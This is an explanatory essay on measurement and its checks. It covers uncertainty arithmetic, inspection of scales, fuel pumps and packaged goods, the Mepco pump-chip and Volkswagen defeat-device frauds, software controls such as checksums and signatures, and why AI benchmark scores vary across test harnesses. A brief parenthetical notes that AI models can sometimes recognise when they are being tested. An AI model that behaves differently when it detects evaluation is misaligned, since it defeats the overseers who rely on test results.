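Suppose one laboratory finds that a flask holds 1,000.12 ml, give or take 0.10 ml, and the agreed reference value is 1,000.02 ml, give or take 0.05 ml. The results differ by 0.10 ml. The laboratory passes because this is less than their combined uncertainty, √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.11 ml. If it had claimed an uncertainty of 0.05 ml, the combined uncertainty would have been only 0.07 ml, and the same measurement would have failed. The test therefore catches laboratories that exaggerate their precision as well as those that measure badly.

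The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), founded under a 1955 convention, writes model regulations for measuring instruments and runs a certification system so that manufacturers don't have to repeat the same design tests in every country. Its recommendations have legal force only where a government adopts them.

### One shop scale, from design to repair

Someone checks and marks a pint glass once, and a pub uses it until it breaks. An electronic shop scale can drift, and people can adjust it, so the law provides for several checks. legalguide.ie's *Legal Metrology* describes the Irish rules.

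The manufacturer first needs type approval for the design. A sensor in the scale, called a load cell, turns the force of the goods into a small voltage, and the scale uses stored settings to convert that voltage into a weight. In an example from NIST, 1.75 millivolts corresponds to 2.50 kilograms. Anyone who could change those settings unnoticed could make the scale show any weight they liked. The examiners therefore check that the scale is accurate and that its seals protect every function that affects the result.

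Some American scales go through an extra check. The manufacturer tests random samples from the production line, and an outside body audits the tests and the equipment.

Each scale is then verified before a shop uses it. In Ireland, an inspector or a state-authorised private firm can do this. Britain also allows approved outsiders to do it. Kent County Council's *Weighing equipment in use for trade* warns traders not to use a scale without the right stamp or stickers.

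Irish inspectors normally return at least every two years, sometimes without notice. They can stop a shop from using a scale if it is inaccurate or damaged, if the shop uses it for the wrong purpose, or if somebody has repaired it since its last verification. If the error is over the limit by no more than a tenth, the inspector may instead give the owner 20 working days to fix it.

Breaking a seal cancels the verification automatically. A repairer may break one but must tell the user, who then has to get the scale verified again as soon as practicable. The scale loses its legal status because nobody has officially checked it since the repair, even though it may well be more accurate than before. The British *Weights and Measures Act 1985* has a similar rule for equipment that officials may stamp only after installation. If someone takes it apart and reinstalls it, even in the same place,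 the old stamp no longer permits its use for trade.

### What a calibration certificate contains

Verification ends in a mark that anyone can recognise. Calibration ends in a document that takes more effort to read. Under the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, a calibration certificate normally has to include:

- the names of the laboratory and the customer, a unique reference number, and the person who authorised the certificate
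- the identity and condition of the instrument, the method, and the dates of the calibration and of the certificate
- the results, with their units and measurement uncertainty
- the conditions that could have influenced the results, such as temperature
- a statement of how the results are traceable to recognised standards
- the results before and after any adjustment or repair, if both are available
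- a statement that the results apply only to the item calibrated.

The "before" results are easy to overlook, but the instrument's owner needs them. If a flask was 3 ml out when it arrived and the laboratory corrected it, everything measured with the flask in the previous months may be wrong by that amount.

Calibration does not pass or fail an instrument, so even a very inaccurate flask can have a valid certificate. But a customer can ask the laboratory to add a statement that the instrument meets a specification. The laboratory must then say which specification it used and how it accounted for measurement uncertainty.

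The certificate also describes the flask only as it was when calibrated. It doesn't guarantee that the flask will hold the same volume next month, that the owner will read it properly, or that volume is the right thing to measure. A flask can show that a customer received a pint of liquid, but not whether the liquid was beer. The laboratory can't recommend a date for the next calibration unless the customer has agreed to it.

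### How sure can an inspector be that a pint is short?

Under European rules that Britain took into its own law, a pint drinking glass filled to the brim must hold at least a pint. It may hold up to 10 ml plus 5% more, which is about 38 ml, so the legal range is roughly 568 to 607 ml.

An inspector might test a glass by filling it to the brim with water from a calibrated flask whose certificate gives an uncertainty of ±1.0 ml at about 95% confidence. To combine this with other uncertainties, the inspector first halves it to get the standard uncertainty, 0.5 ml, which works like a standard deviation. It is also hard to see exactly when the glass is full, which contributes another 1.2 ml, estimated from repeated trials.

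If the two are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.5² + 1.2²) = √1.69 = 1.3 ml

Adding them would give 1.7 ml, which is too pessimistic because the two errors will sometimes partly cancel. Doubling 1.3 ml gives ±2.6 ml, again at about 95% confidence. A flawless flask would only reduce the 1.3 ml to 1.2 ml, so the inspector would do better to find a more reliable way of judging the brim.

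The rule fails if the errors are not independent. Someone who fills a gallon jug with eight pours from a pint measure that is 0.5 ml short will end up 4 ml short. The square-root rule would predict about 1.4 ml, because it assumes that some pours will be over and others under. It also underestimates the total error when benchmark questions all contain the same mistake.

A common rule is that the error of an inspector's standard should be less than a third of the tolerance. NIST's Handbook 44 applies this rule to the combined error and uncertainty of a standard used without correction. The square-root formula shows why a third is often enough. If the other uncertainties combine to 3 units and the standard's uncertainty is 1, the total is √(9 + 1), or 3.16, an increase of 5%. If the standard were as uncertain as everything else combined, the total would rise by 41%.

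A constant error in the standard is more serious because it moves every result the same way. If the tolerance is 6 units and the standard is off by 2, an instrument with a true error of 4 or 8 could appear to be on the limit, depending on the direction of the standard's error. The rule of a third limits this effect but does not remove it.

Now suppose the glass appears to hold 569.6 ml. This is 1.3 ml above the legal minimum, exactly one standard uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspector knows nothing else about the glass, there is about a 16% chance that it is really short. The inspector has to choose a decision rule:

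- Taking the reading at face value, the glass passes, and so does anything that reads at least 568.3 ml.
- To keep the chance of passing a short glass below about 2.5%, the inspector would require a reading of at least 570.9 ml. This glass would not pass.
- To be equally sure before penalising the owner, the inspector would act only on a reading below 565.7 ml. This glass would be safe.

Any reading between 565.7 and 570.9 ml is in doubt. Lawmakers have to decide whether the drinker or the publican gets the benefit of that doubt, because it can't be settled mathematically. Their choice matters most when many instruments are near the limit. A sensible glassmaker avoids the problem by aiming for the middle of the permitted range, about 587 ml.

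The inspector can reduce the uncertainty by repeating the test. Averaging four fillings halves the brim uncertainty to 0.6 ml but leaves the flask's uncertainty at 0.5 ml. The combined uncertainty falls to √(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.78 ml. If the average is still 569.6 ml, the chance that the glass is short drops to about 5%. More fillings would bring the combined uncertainty closer to 0.5 ml, but it could not go lower without a better flask.

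### When to calibrate again

The 1878 Act fixed its intervals in advance, as did the older Irish regulations reproduced on legalguide.ie, which had officials compare their everyday standards with the local standard every six months. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, but they mean that a measure kept in a cupboard is checked as often as one that goes out in a van every day.

ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, a joint guide from ILAC and OIML, describes how to base the interval between calibrations on the instrument's own history. The owner chooses the first interval from experience, the manufacturer's advice, how heavily the instrument will be used and how much an error would matter. The simplest method, a staircase, then adjusts the interval after each calibration. If the instrument's error is well within the limit, say less than 80% of it, the next interval is longer. Otherwise, it is shorter.

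Another method tracks the drift. Suppose a laboratory wants the error of a metal measure never to exceed 2.0 ml. Four calibrations, two years apart, have found errors of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 ml. The measure has drifted 0.8 ml in six years, or about 0.13 ml a year. The laboratory reserves 0.4 ml for calibration uncertainty, which leaves 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.8 ml for further drift. At the present rate, the measure would drift that far in another six years. With only four readings, a cautious laboratory would probably recalibrate after three or four years.

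For some equipment, hours of use are a better guide than months to when recalibration is due. The owner can also make quick checks between calibrations and send the instrument to the laboratory if a check looks wrong. These checks are worthwhile because both the staircase and the drift calculation assume that the instrument will behave as it has in the past, which no longer holds once someone has dropped it.

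### Packages and averages

Each draught pint has to be a full pint, and a seller can't make up for a short one by giving another customer extra. The rule for bottled beer is different because a filling machine varies slightly from bottle to bottle, and a packer who had to guarantee every bottle would need to overfill nearly all of them.

The *Weights and Measures Act 1985* placed duties on packers, and regulations of 2006 now set out the rules in Britain. A batch of bottles labelled 500 ml must contain an average of at least 500 ml per bottle. No more than about one bottle in forty may be short by more than 15 ml, called the tolerable negative error. No bottle may be short by more than twice that, so none may contain less than 470 ml.

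Inspectors can't open every bottle, so they test a sample. In the European reference test for a batch of 2,000, they measure 50. The average of a sample can fall slightly below 500 ml by chance even if the batch is fine, so the test makes an allowance that depends on how much the bottles vary. The batch passes if the sample average is at least

500 − 0.379 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the 50 bottles. If the average is 498.8 ml and s is 4 ml, the minimum is 498.5 ml and the batch passes. If s is only 2 ml, the minimum rises to 499.2 ml and the same average fails. With such consistent bottles, chance is no longer a good explanation for the shortfall.

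The inspectors also count the bottles below 485 ml. The batch passes this part if there are two or fewer and fails if there are five or more. If there are three or four, they measure another 50 bottles and allow up to six in the full hundred. The test is designed to favour the packer when the result is uncertain, so some batches that are slightly short on average will pass.

A single bottle containing 490 ml is therefore no evidence that the packer broke the rules, but one containing 465 ml breaks them whatever the batch average.

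## What inspectors find, and how software has cheated them

The US rule for packages, much like Britain's rule for bottled beer, sets one limit for the average of a sample and another for any single package. In spring 1997, after scattered reports of underfilled cartons, inspectors in twenty states applied this rule to milk, other dairy products and juice. Surveys like this show how accurate measures are in practice, but it is much harder to tell whether inspection made them accurate.

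### School milk before and after a bad report

The inspectors tested 1,638 lots, each a group of packages of one product from one packer with the same expiry date. They measured 12 containers at random from a lot of 200 one-gallon containers, for example, and failed the lot if any of the 12 was more than 2½ fluid ounces short. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Milk* (1997), just over 40% of all lots failed, as did 45% of milk lots. Chance explains few of these failures, because the procedure passes about 97% of acceptable lots.

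The US Department of Agriculture, which subsidises school meals, then wrote to every dairy and distributor that had supplied short cartons to schools. It told them to correct the problem and repay the schools. Several states taught dairies the inspectors' own test. In March and April 1998, inspectors from 44 states, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands tested another 3,355 lots of milk. The follow-up report from the Federal Trade Commission (1998) gives these pass rates:

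| Where inspectors tested the milk | Passed in 1997 | Passed in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 45.8% | 82.9% |
| Hospitals, universities and other institutions | 45.1% | 72.0% |
| Shops and wholesalers | 61.9% | 81.8% |
| Packers and dairies | 66.1% | 80.1% |
| All milk | 54.6% | 81.3% |

State officials chose the sites. In 1997 they tried to cover as many places as they could, without regard to earlier inspection results, but they did not pick at random. The percentages for the milk they tested therefore can't be projected to the whole country.

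Compliance clearly improved that year, but inspection came with bad publicity, training, demands for repayment and the threat of fines, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The Federal Trade Commission staff noticed that the 26 jurisdictions that joined in 1998 passed 81.0% of their lots, almost the same as the 81.7% in the twenty original states. They took this as a sign that the first study had influenced dairies everywhere. It may have, but nobody had tested milk in the new jurisdictions in 1997, so their pass rate could already have been about 81%. The rise in the original twenty states, from 54.6% to 81.7%, is better evidence.

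In 1997, 54% of milk lots failed in schools and hospitals, where few states had regularly inspected milk, against 36% in shops and dairies. The 1998 results count against carton size as the explanation for this difference. Schools mostly serve half-pints, which failed far more often than gallons, but in 1998 schools did slightly better than shops while still serving mainly half-pints. Dairies could evidently fill small cartons accurately once they paid attention to them.

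### A pint in the pub

Trading standards officers enforce weights and measures law for local councils in Britain. In 2024, officers from eight councils and from Northern Ireland bought 137 drinks in 77 pubs and bars and measured them. Their professional body, the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, published the results in *Over Two Thirds of UK Beer and Wine Servings are Short Measures* (2024). Ninety-six drinks, or 70%, were short. The rate was 86% for beer and 43% for wine, which implies about 74 short beers out of 86 and 22 short wines out of 51.

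The figure for beer depends on what counts as a full pint. The officers counted only liquid, although froth is legally part of the pint. The BBC's *Pour a proper pint, Trading Standards tells pubs* adds that only about a third of the beers were short after allowing for the industry-standard 5% head. On that basis, roughly 50 of the 137 drinks (37%) were short, about half the headline figure.

The Chartered Trading Standards Institute called the survey a snapshot, and its announcement does not explain how officers chose the pubs. Many other councils wanted to take part but did not own the basic equipment for measuring beer and wine. Swindon Borough Council's *Short measures being served in some pubs and bars* (2024) describes a smaller check of ten venues that also found 70% of drinks short.

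Neither survey compared pubs that inspectors visit often with pubs they rarely visit, so neither can show what inspection achieves. The national survey does show the limits of checking instruments, because officers found staff using measures incorrectly or using the wrong ones. For example, staff can underfill a pint glass that carries a valid mark.

### Nineteen fuel pumps in twenty

Fuel pumps do much better. In 2012, according to Zev Yaroslavsky, 94% of the pumps in Los Angeles County were within the limits, and most of the failures were borderline or in the customer's favour. Farm Progress' *Gas price pain* gives a pass rate of 95% for all of California. Sonoma County's inspectors fail about 5% of the fuel meters they test, according to the county's *Weights and Measures Frequently Asked Questions*.

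Los Angeles County aims to test every grade of fuel at every pump each year, so its result is close to a full count and doesn't depend on who picked the sample. But a full count leaves no uninspected pumps for comparison. Inspection intervals do vary between counties, since Sonoma inspects stations every year while Santa Clara County's *Shopper FAQs* gives an interval of two years. A researcher could compare their failure rates, but would have to adjust for both counties returning sooner to stations that fail. Otherwise, frequent inspection might appear to cause bad pumps.

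Nevada's inspectors visit every station once a year without warning. In the Las Vegas Sun's *Importance of pump inspectors magnified*, officials say that violations fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 13% a few years later, and that about 5% of pumps were badly calibrated in the year to June 2003. They credit "vigorous enforcement" and the new electronic pumps that environmental rules had forced station owners to buy. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the 5% covers only calibration and the earlier figures may include other faults. One Las Vegas inspector found some kind of problem, including leaky nozzles and cracked hoses, in about 10% of pumps.

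These surveys fit the idea that measures are more accurate where officials check them regularly, but none of them proves it. The pass rates for pumps also reflect what customers get only if a pump works the same way for a customer as for an inspector.

### Twelve petrol stations in southern California

In October 1998, police arrested four men over a fraud at stations that Mepco Oil owned or managed. Someone had altered the computer chips in 140 pump meters at 12 stations in Los Angeles, Orange, Kern and San Bernardino counties so that the pumps displayed more petrol than they delivered. Prosecutors estimated the total loss at $1 million over roughly a year, or about $1 per customer. Those figures imply about a million affected sales, or around 20 a day from each altered pump, which is plausible for a busy station.

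Inspectors normally missed the altered pumps because the pumps were accurate at one, five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors routinely tested. Cato Fiksdal, the county's interim head of weights and measures, explained this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up*. An inspector could follow the test perfectly and still pass an altered pump. The pump couldn't predict when a customer would stop, so the display presumably ran ahead of the fuel and came back into line at those three volumes.

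After customers complained, undercover inspectors bought odd amounts of petrol and found that the pumps delivered less than they showed. The prosecutor, Thomas Papageorge, thought station staff might not have known about the fraud, since it did not need their help. Those charged included Mepco managers and a pump technician.

Mepco and its president settled a civil case, without admitting liability, for $640,000, which covered penalties, the cost of the investigation and training for inspections of this kind. Zev Yaroslavsky records that in 1999 a station owner and his brother pleaded guilty to felony conspiracy.

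Soon after the arrests, the Los Angeles Times checked whether neighbouring Ventura County had the same problem and published the results in *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering*. Reporters borrowed a certified measuring vessel and tested one pump at each of 15 stations. The only pump outside the limit gave too much. But the reporters drew exactly one gallon at each station, which was one of the three amounts that the altered pumps delivered correctly. The results were good evidence that the meters were in adjustment, but they showed almost nothing about this type of fraud.

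### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen used a similar trick on a much larger scale. In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers while the driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and software can easily distinguish these conditions from a normal journey. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022), a paper on software for interpreting DNA evidence, describes Volkswagen's code among its examples of software failure. A part of the program labelled the "acoustic condition" detected the test and switched on the systems that reduced nitrogen oxide emissions.

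Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that the diesel Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the official limit. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated.

Kirill Levchenko, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, later led a team that found the code. They got copies from Volkswagen's maintenance website and from forums for car enthusiasts. The program had been available to anyone who knew where to look, but its label didn't reveal its purpose.

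In both cases the official test was predictable, and people discovered the fraud by taking measurements during ordinary use. (AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, even if nobody programmed them to.) The cases differ in who cheated, so a defence that stops one may not stop the other. In California, somebody altered pumps that had left the factory with legitimate software, whereas Volkswagen itself put the cheating code into its cars.

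### Seals, logs and checksums

The oldest defence is a physical seal, which Nevada's inspectors put on every pump. A station that breaks a seal, for example to make a repair, must tell the state within 24 hours, and an inspector then returns. This stops an owner from quietly turning the adjusting screw. But a seal protects only the parts it covers, and technicians have good reasons to break seals. If a dishonest technician had installed an altered chip and reported the repair, an inspector who drew exactly five gallons would have passed the pump and resealed it.

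The event logger in an electronic pump, also called an audit log, is harder to replace than a wire and a lead tag. If it showed 14 changes at the last inspection and shows 16 now, the inspector can compare the two new entries with the repair records. Because the count can't go down, this catches an owner who sets the pump to deliver less fuel than it displays after an inspection and restores it before the next one. It misses a fraudulent program that leaves its own changes out of the log, or a replacement circuit board that displays whatever number the inspector expects.

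Officials therefore also try to control the software itself. In Europe, the main guidance is software guide 7.2 from WELMEC, the association of European legal metrology authorities. OIML has a similar international document, D 31, revised in 2023. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) explains how the two apply to modern instruments. Both documents distinguish legally relevant software, which affects the measurement or its protection, from the instrument's other software. In a fuel pump, the code that turns pulses from the flow sensor into litres is legally relevant, but the code that plays advertisements is not.

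European law requires the legally relevant part of the software to be identifiable and not improperly influenced by the rest. WELMEC's solution is to separate the two and define exactly what may pass between them. The advertising program might be able to read the volume but have no command to change it. Separation also lets the manufacturer update the advertisements without a new examination of the meter. It protects the measurement from faults and tampering in the rest of the software, but not from those in the legally relevant part.

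An inspector can identify that part by its checksum, a short value calculated from every byte of a program. With a good cryptographic checksum, changing a single character of the program changes the result, and it is practically impossible to write a second program with the same checksum. The examiner records the checksum at type approval. If the software in a pump on the forecourt gives the same checksum, it is the approved software.

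Comparing checksums with the approved one would have exposed the altered chips, as long as the inspector had read the chips with independent equipment. Relying on the checksum the pump reports is much weaker, because a fraudulent program can display the approved one.

Checksums don't protect against a manufacturer that cheats from the start. If a regulator had recorded the checksum of Volkswagen's software at approval, every car with that version would have matched it. Checksums also don't reveal honest mistakes, because they only confirm that a copy is the correct version, and that version may itself contain the fault. Ireland's national system for medical images, which went into use in 2008, failed to pass the "<" symbol on to other programs. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* repeats the example of a report that an artery was less than 50% blocked, which would appear as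 a report that it was 50% blocked. A hospital radiologist noticed the problem in 2017, and a review found that it had harmed no patients.

An examiner can look for both problems by reading the source code. That takes time and skill, and a test-detecting routine with a dull name is easy to overlook among thousands of others.

### Signed readings

A fuel pump's sensor produces electrical pulses as fuel flows, and a computer counts them to work out the volume. Someone who can put a chip between the sensor and the display can add pulses or multiply the count. Digital signatures make this tampering detectable. The sensor unit holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to attach a code to each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that sensor and that nobody has changed it since. Brazil's metrology institute, Inmetro, has adopted rules for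 fuel pumps that sign their readings this way.

If the sensor signs a reading of 18.00 litres and an added chip changes it to 20.00, the signature no longer matches, and the chip can't make a new one without the private key. Unlike a seal, a signature also protects each sale separately, so a customer could in principle check a receipt.

But a signature establishes only where a reading came from. If someone tampers with the meter before the point where the unit signs, the pump will produce a perfectly signed false reading. The same is true if a manufacturer puts dishonest code inside the sensor unit, or if somebody steals the key. Officials still need to compare the signed volume with fuel in a prover. (Secure enclaves for AI tests also use signatures, and have a similar limit.)

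### Odd amounts and anonymous customers

All the defences above protect the instrument. The other approach is to make the test harder to predict.

The simplest safeguard is an unannounced visit, which catches an owner who needs a few hours' notice to reset a pump or replace a broken seal. Such visits would have done little against the altered chips in California, which worked automatically and needed no preparation before an inspection.

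Inspectors can counter that fraud by varying the quantity they test. Suppose a pump is accurate only at one, five and ten gallons, and short by more than the tolerance at every other amount. If an inspector picks a random amount from 1.0 to 10.0 gallons, in steps of a tenth, the chance of picking one of the three accurate amounts is 3 in 91, or about 3%. With two random draws, the chance that both are accurate amounts is about 0.1%. In practice the inspector would be slightly more likely to miss the fraud, since the shortage just above or below an accurate amount might be too small to detect. Inspectors would also need other equipment for odd amounts, because a five-gallon prover has a scale only around the five-gallon mark.

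A more careful fraudster could look for other signs of an inspection. For example, an official test includes dispensing fuel very slowly, which few customers do. An accomplice could also switch the fraud off when an inspector's truck arrives. Undercover purchases are the best defense because they look like ordinary sales.

Test purchases also work against a pump that cheats only occasionally. If it shorts one sale in ten at random, a single purchase has a 10% chance of catching it, and twenty purchases have a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Few inspection offices could afford to buy fuel twenty times from every pump, so they have to choose which pumps to test. In the California case, complaints guided that choice. Many drivers complain only because they have misjudged the size of their tanks, but inspectors who ignored every complaint would probably have missed this fraud.

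An owner can still exploit the tolerance. A pump that is short by five cubic inches on every five-gallon sale is within the six-cubic-inch limit, so random test amounts and undercover visits would find nothing illegal. The customer loses 0.43% of each sale. If every pump in California did this, the loss would be about 65 million gallons a year, based on Farm Progress's figure of 15 billion gallons of petrol sold. European rules forbid manufacturers to use the error limits systematically in one party's favour, and Thiel expects examiners to detect software that does so before it reaches the market, but that would not stop an owner from adjusting the pumps later. Inspectors could find the pattern by comparing results across pumps. If honest errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance that all twenty pumps at a station are short is about one in a million. A repairer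 who adjusted them all with the same faulty prover could produce the same pattern innocently, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of fraud.

### When the instrument contains a neural network

The controls on software rely on an examiner being able to work out what approved code will do. This is difficult with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, set by training on data. According to Thiel, few measuring instruments under legal control use AI so far. OIML has nevertheless begun to write rules for those that do, and the first problem it faced was that some networks keep learning after approval.

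D 31 already divided an instrument's legally relevant settings into two types. Type-specific parameters are the same in every instrument of a given design, and changing them requires a certified update. Device-specific parameters belong to a single instrument, such as the adjustment that corrects one scale's error, and can change without a new approval if the instrument records the change. The 2023 revision adds a "dynamic module", which is legally relevant software whose behaviour depends on device-specific parameters that may change during use, and which may include machine learning.

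A network may adapt within limits that the examiner has approved in advance. If it changes a type-specific parameter or its own structure, for instance by adding a layer, it may need a new certificate. Whether it can keep learning in use therefore depends largely on how its weights are classified. OIML's *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning* treats the weights of a deep-learning model as type-specific, which would normally keep them fixed, but Thiel describes learning in use as a change to device-specific parameters. A manufacturer who wants an instrument to keep learning has a reason to classify its weights as device-specific.

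D 31 also provides for a "snapshot" of a module that changes, which is a fixed copy that can include the network's structure, its weights at that moment and a history of how they changed. If a customer disputes a reading from March, an investigator with the right snapshot could run the March version again. With only the current version, the investigator couldn't tell whether the instrument was wrong in March or has changed since.

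Even if the weights never change, a harder problem remains. OIML acknowledges that an assessor who knows every weight still cannot judge from them how the model will perform in complex situations, and calls this a challenge "for any regulatory framework". An examiner who tests a conventional fuel meter at low and high flow can reasonably assume that its error changes smoothly in between. That assumption is less safe for a neural network, because small disturbances in the input can have a large effect on the output. Testing every combination of inputs is impractical, since trying ten values of each input would take ten billion tests for a network with only ten inputs.

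One way to avoid this is to keep the network out of the measurement. In a smart electricity meter, ordinary approved software could measure the current while a separate AI module looks for unusual patterns in the results. Germany has begun to log possible faults in smart-meter readings for a person to judge afterwards. Separation works well there because the customer's bill does not depend on the network, but it does not help when the network itself produces the reading.

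OIML's practical advice is still at an early stage. Its *Guidance on AI and legal metrology* (2026) describes itself as a starting point and consists mainly of terminology, regulations and further reading. *Legal Metrology in the Age of AI Regulation 2024/1689* (2025), by the certification company NMi, lists instruments that change after approval among the field's unsolved problems. The legal position also causes confusion. OIML cites Thiel's article for the view that smart meters with AI count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but Thiel concludes that they generally do not, because they are not safety components.

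An AI evaluation harness has the same problem when its scorer is another AI model. A checksum can confirm that the scorer's weights are the approved ones, but the only way to find out how well the scorer marks answers is to test it on answers whose correct marks people already know.

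## How far AI scores depend on the test software

Before trusting a measuring instrument, scientists want to know how closely its readings agree and how small a difference it can detect. A metre rule, for example, can't show which of two sheets of paper is thicker. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued in *Metrology for AI* that people who use AI benchmarks should ask the same questions. AI researchers often ranked two systems by a small difference in score without checking whether the benchmark could detect a difference that small.

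### Rating 353 pairs of words

Their example was WS353, a benchmark for programs that judge how similar two words are. Between 13 and 16 people had rated each of its 353 word pairs from 0 to 10. A program rated the same pairs, and its score was the rank correlation between its ratings and the people's average ratings. A score of 1 meant the program put the pairs in the same order as the people, and a score near 0 meant the two orders were unrelated.

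Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Welty and colleagues treated each person's rating of a word pair as a repeated measurement, and found an average standard deviation of 1.7 points on the ten-point scale. The average rating for "precedent" and "antecedent" was 6.04, but some people rated the pair 9.5 and others 0.

Resolution is the smallest difference an instrument can detect. One estimate came from showing new raters two word pairs at a time and asking which pair was more similar. The new raters agreed with the original order 95% of the time only when the original averages were at least 1.8 points apart. About 46% of the possible comparisons between word pairs had a smaller difference, so much of the original order could be arbitrary.

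They then looked at four programs that other researchers had ranked with WS353 and collected two new sets of human ratings to see whether the results held.

| Program | Score on the original ratings | First new set | Second new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.670 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.563 |

When they compared each program with the original raters one at a time, no two programs differed significantly, so they concluded that WS353 was not precise enough to separate the four. This is probably too pessimistic, because their published figures match a statistical test that treats each program as if a different group of people had judged it, although all four were compared with the same raters. Comparing the programs rater by rater would have removed much of the disagreement between people. The four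 programs also finished in the same order on all three sets of ratings.

The programs' scores changed much more between sets of ratings than their order did. The best program scored 0.670 on the second new set, below the 0.739 that the worst program scored on the original set. Anyone who compared two published scores without knowing which ratings each was based on could have picked the wrong program. Some ratings had probably changed with the news, since the rated similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

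In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called for a separate discipline of "model metrology". Galileo and other early users of microscopes built their own, but specialists took over as the instruments became more complex. In AI, the people who develop models still build most of the benchmarks. Academics benefit when others cite their benchmark, and companies benefit when a benchmark makes their latest product look good.

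Saxon and colleagues want specialists to build tests for particular jobs, with fresh examples each time and rules that an expert in the job can state. A Canadian court held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had promised against company policy. An airline could test for such failures by having another AI model play difficult customers and checking the chatbot's replies against company policy. The proposal is mostly about what to measure, and does not address whether two laboratories running the same test will get the same score.

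### One model, 63.7% or 48.8%

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard that included MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the investigation, which ran the same models and questions through three pieces of test software: the original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's harness.

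The prompts were slightly different. EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", for example. The three programs also had different ways of reading the answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and an evaluator can use those probabilities in several ways:

- The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the answer.
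- HELM took whichever token the model was most likely to write, and marked it correct only if it was the right letter.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives "Zygote" a probability of 30%, A 25% and the other letters less. The original code marks this correct because A is the most probable letter, but HELM marks it wrong because "Zygote" is more probable than A. EleutherAI's method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so the result also depends on how the answers are worded. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each gets 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, while an answer of four such tokens gets 0.0625. An evaluator can correct for length, but that choice also affects the score.

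| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B scored higher than LLaMA-65B on EleutherAI's harness but lower on the other two test programs. Adding a constant to every score would not have fixed the leaderboard, because EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the original code did, Falcon-40B about 3 points lower, and GPT-NeoX-20B 7 points higher. A fuel meter with this fault would read low for one brand of petrol and high for another.

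It is hard to say which method was right. Comparing only the four letters gives a model credit even if it would have written something else, which may inflate the scores of weak models. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models do not always provide. EleutherAI's contributors resolved the discrepancy by changing their harness to match the original code.

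Developers also chose their own prompts. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that this non-standard prompting had made developers' published MMLU scores hard to compare. Stanford therefore tested the models itself with simple, uniform prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

### How often this happens

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations commonly differ by up to 20 percentage points. It counts more than two dozen harnesses, the software that runs the evaluations. It describes only one case of differing scores in detail, that of LLaMA.

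A project that includes IBM collects published results in one database. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database holds results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 reporting formats. It keeps both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, with the details that explain the difference. Such details are usually missing. According to IBM Research, model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time and gave settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. Units can also vary, and the database contains results for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, per token, per word and per byte.

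The project also re-ran models on tasks from HELM's leaderboard. Most results matched the official ones, and the team traced the mismatches to faults in procedure. Such a test can therefore be reproducible if people use the same harness and follow the same steps.

Developers have not always followed the same steps when testing their own models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, with three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 and dropped the planning tool. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7, while Google averaged ten for Gemini 3. OpenAI ran only 477 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems, according to the research group Epoch AI.

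Averaging more runs makes a score steadier but does not tend to raise or lower it. Adding a tool or leaving out problems can raise it. A model that solved 70% of OpenAI's 477 problems, or 334, would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it could solve.

### Memory, time and crashed runs

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, running commands on a computer and reading the results. The computer is therefore part of the test, as is the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, manages what it sees and decides when to stop. Epoch AI notes that results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reflect the combination of model and scaffold, because the scaffold can affect performance.

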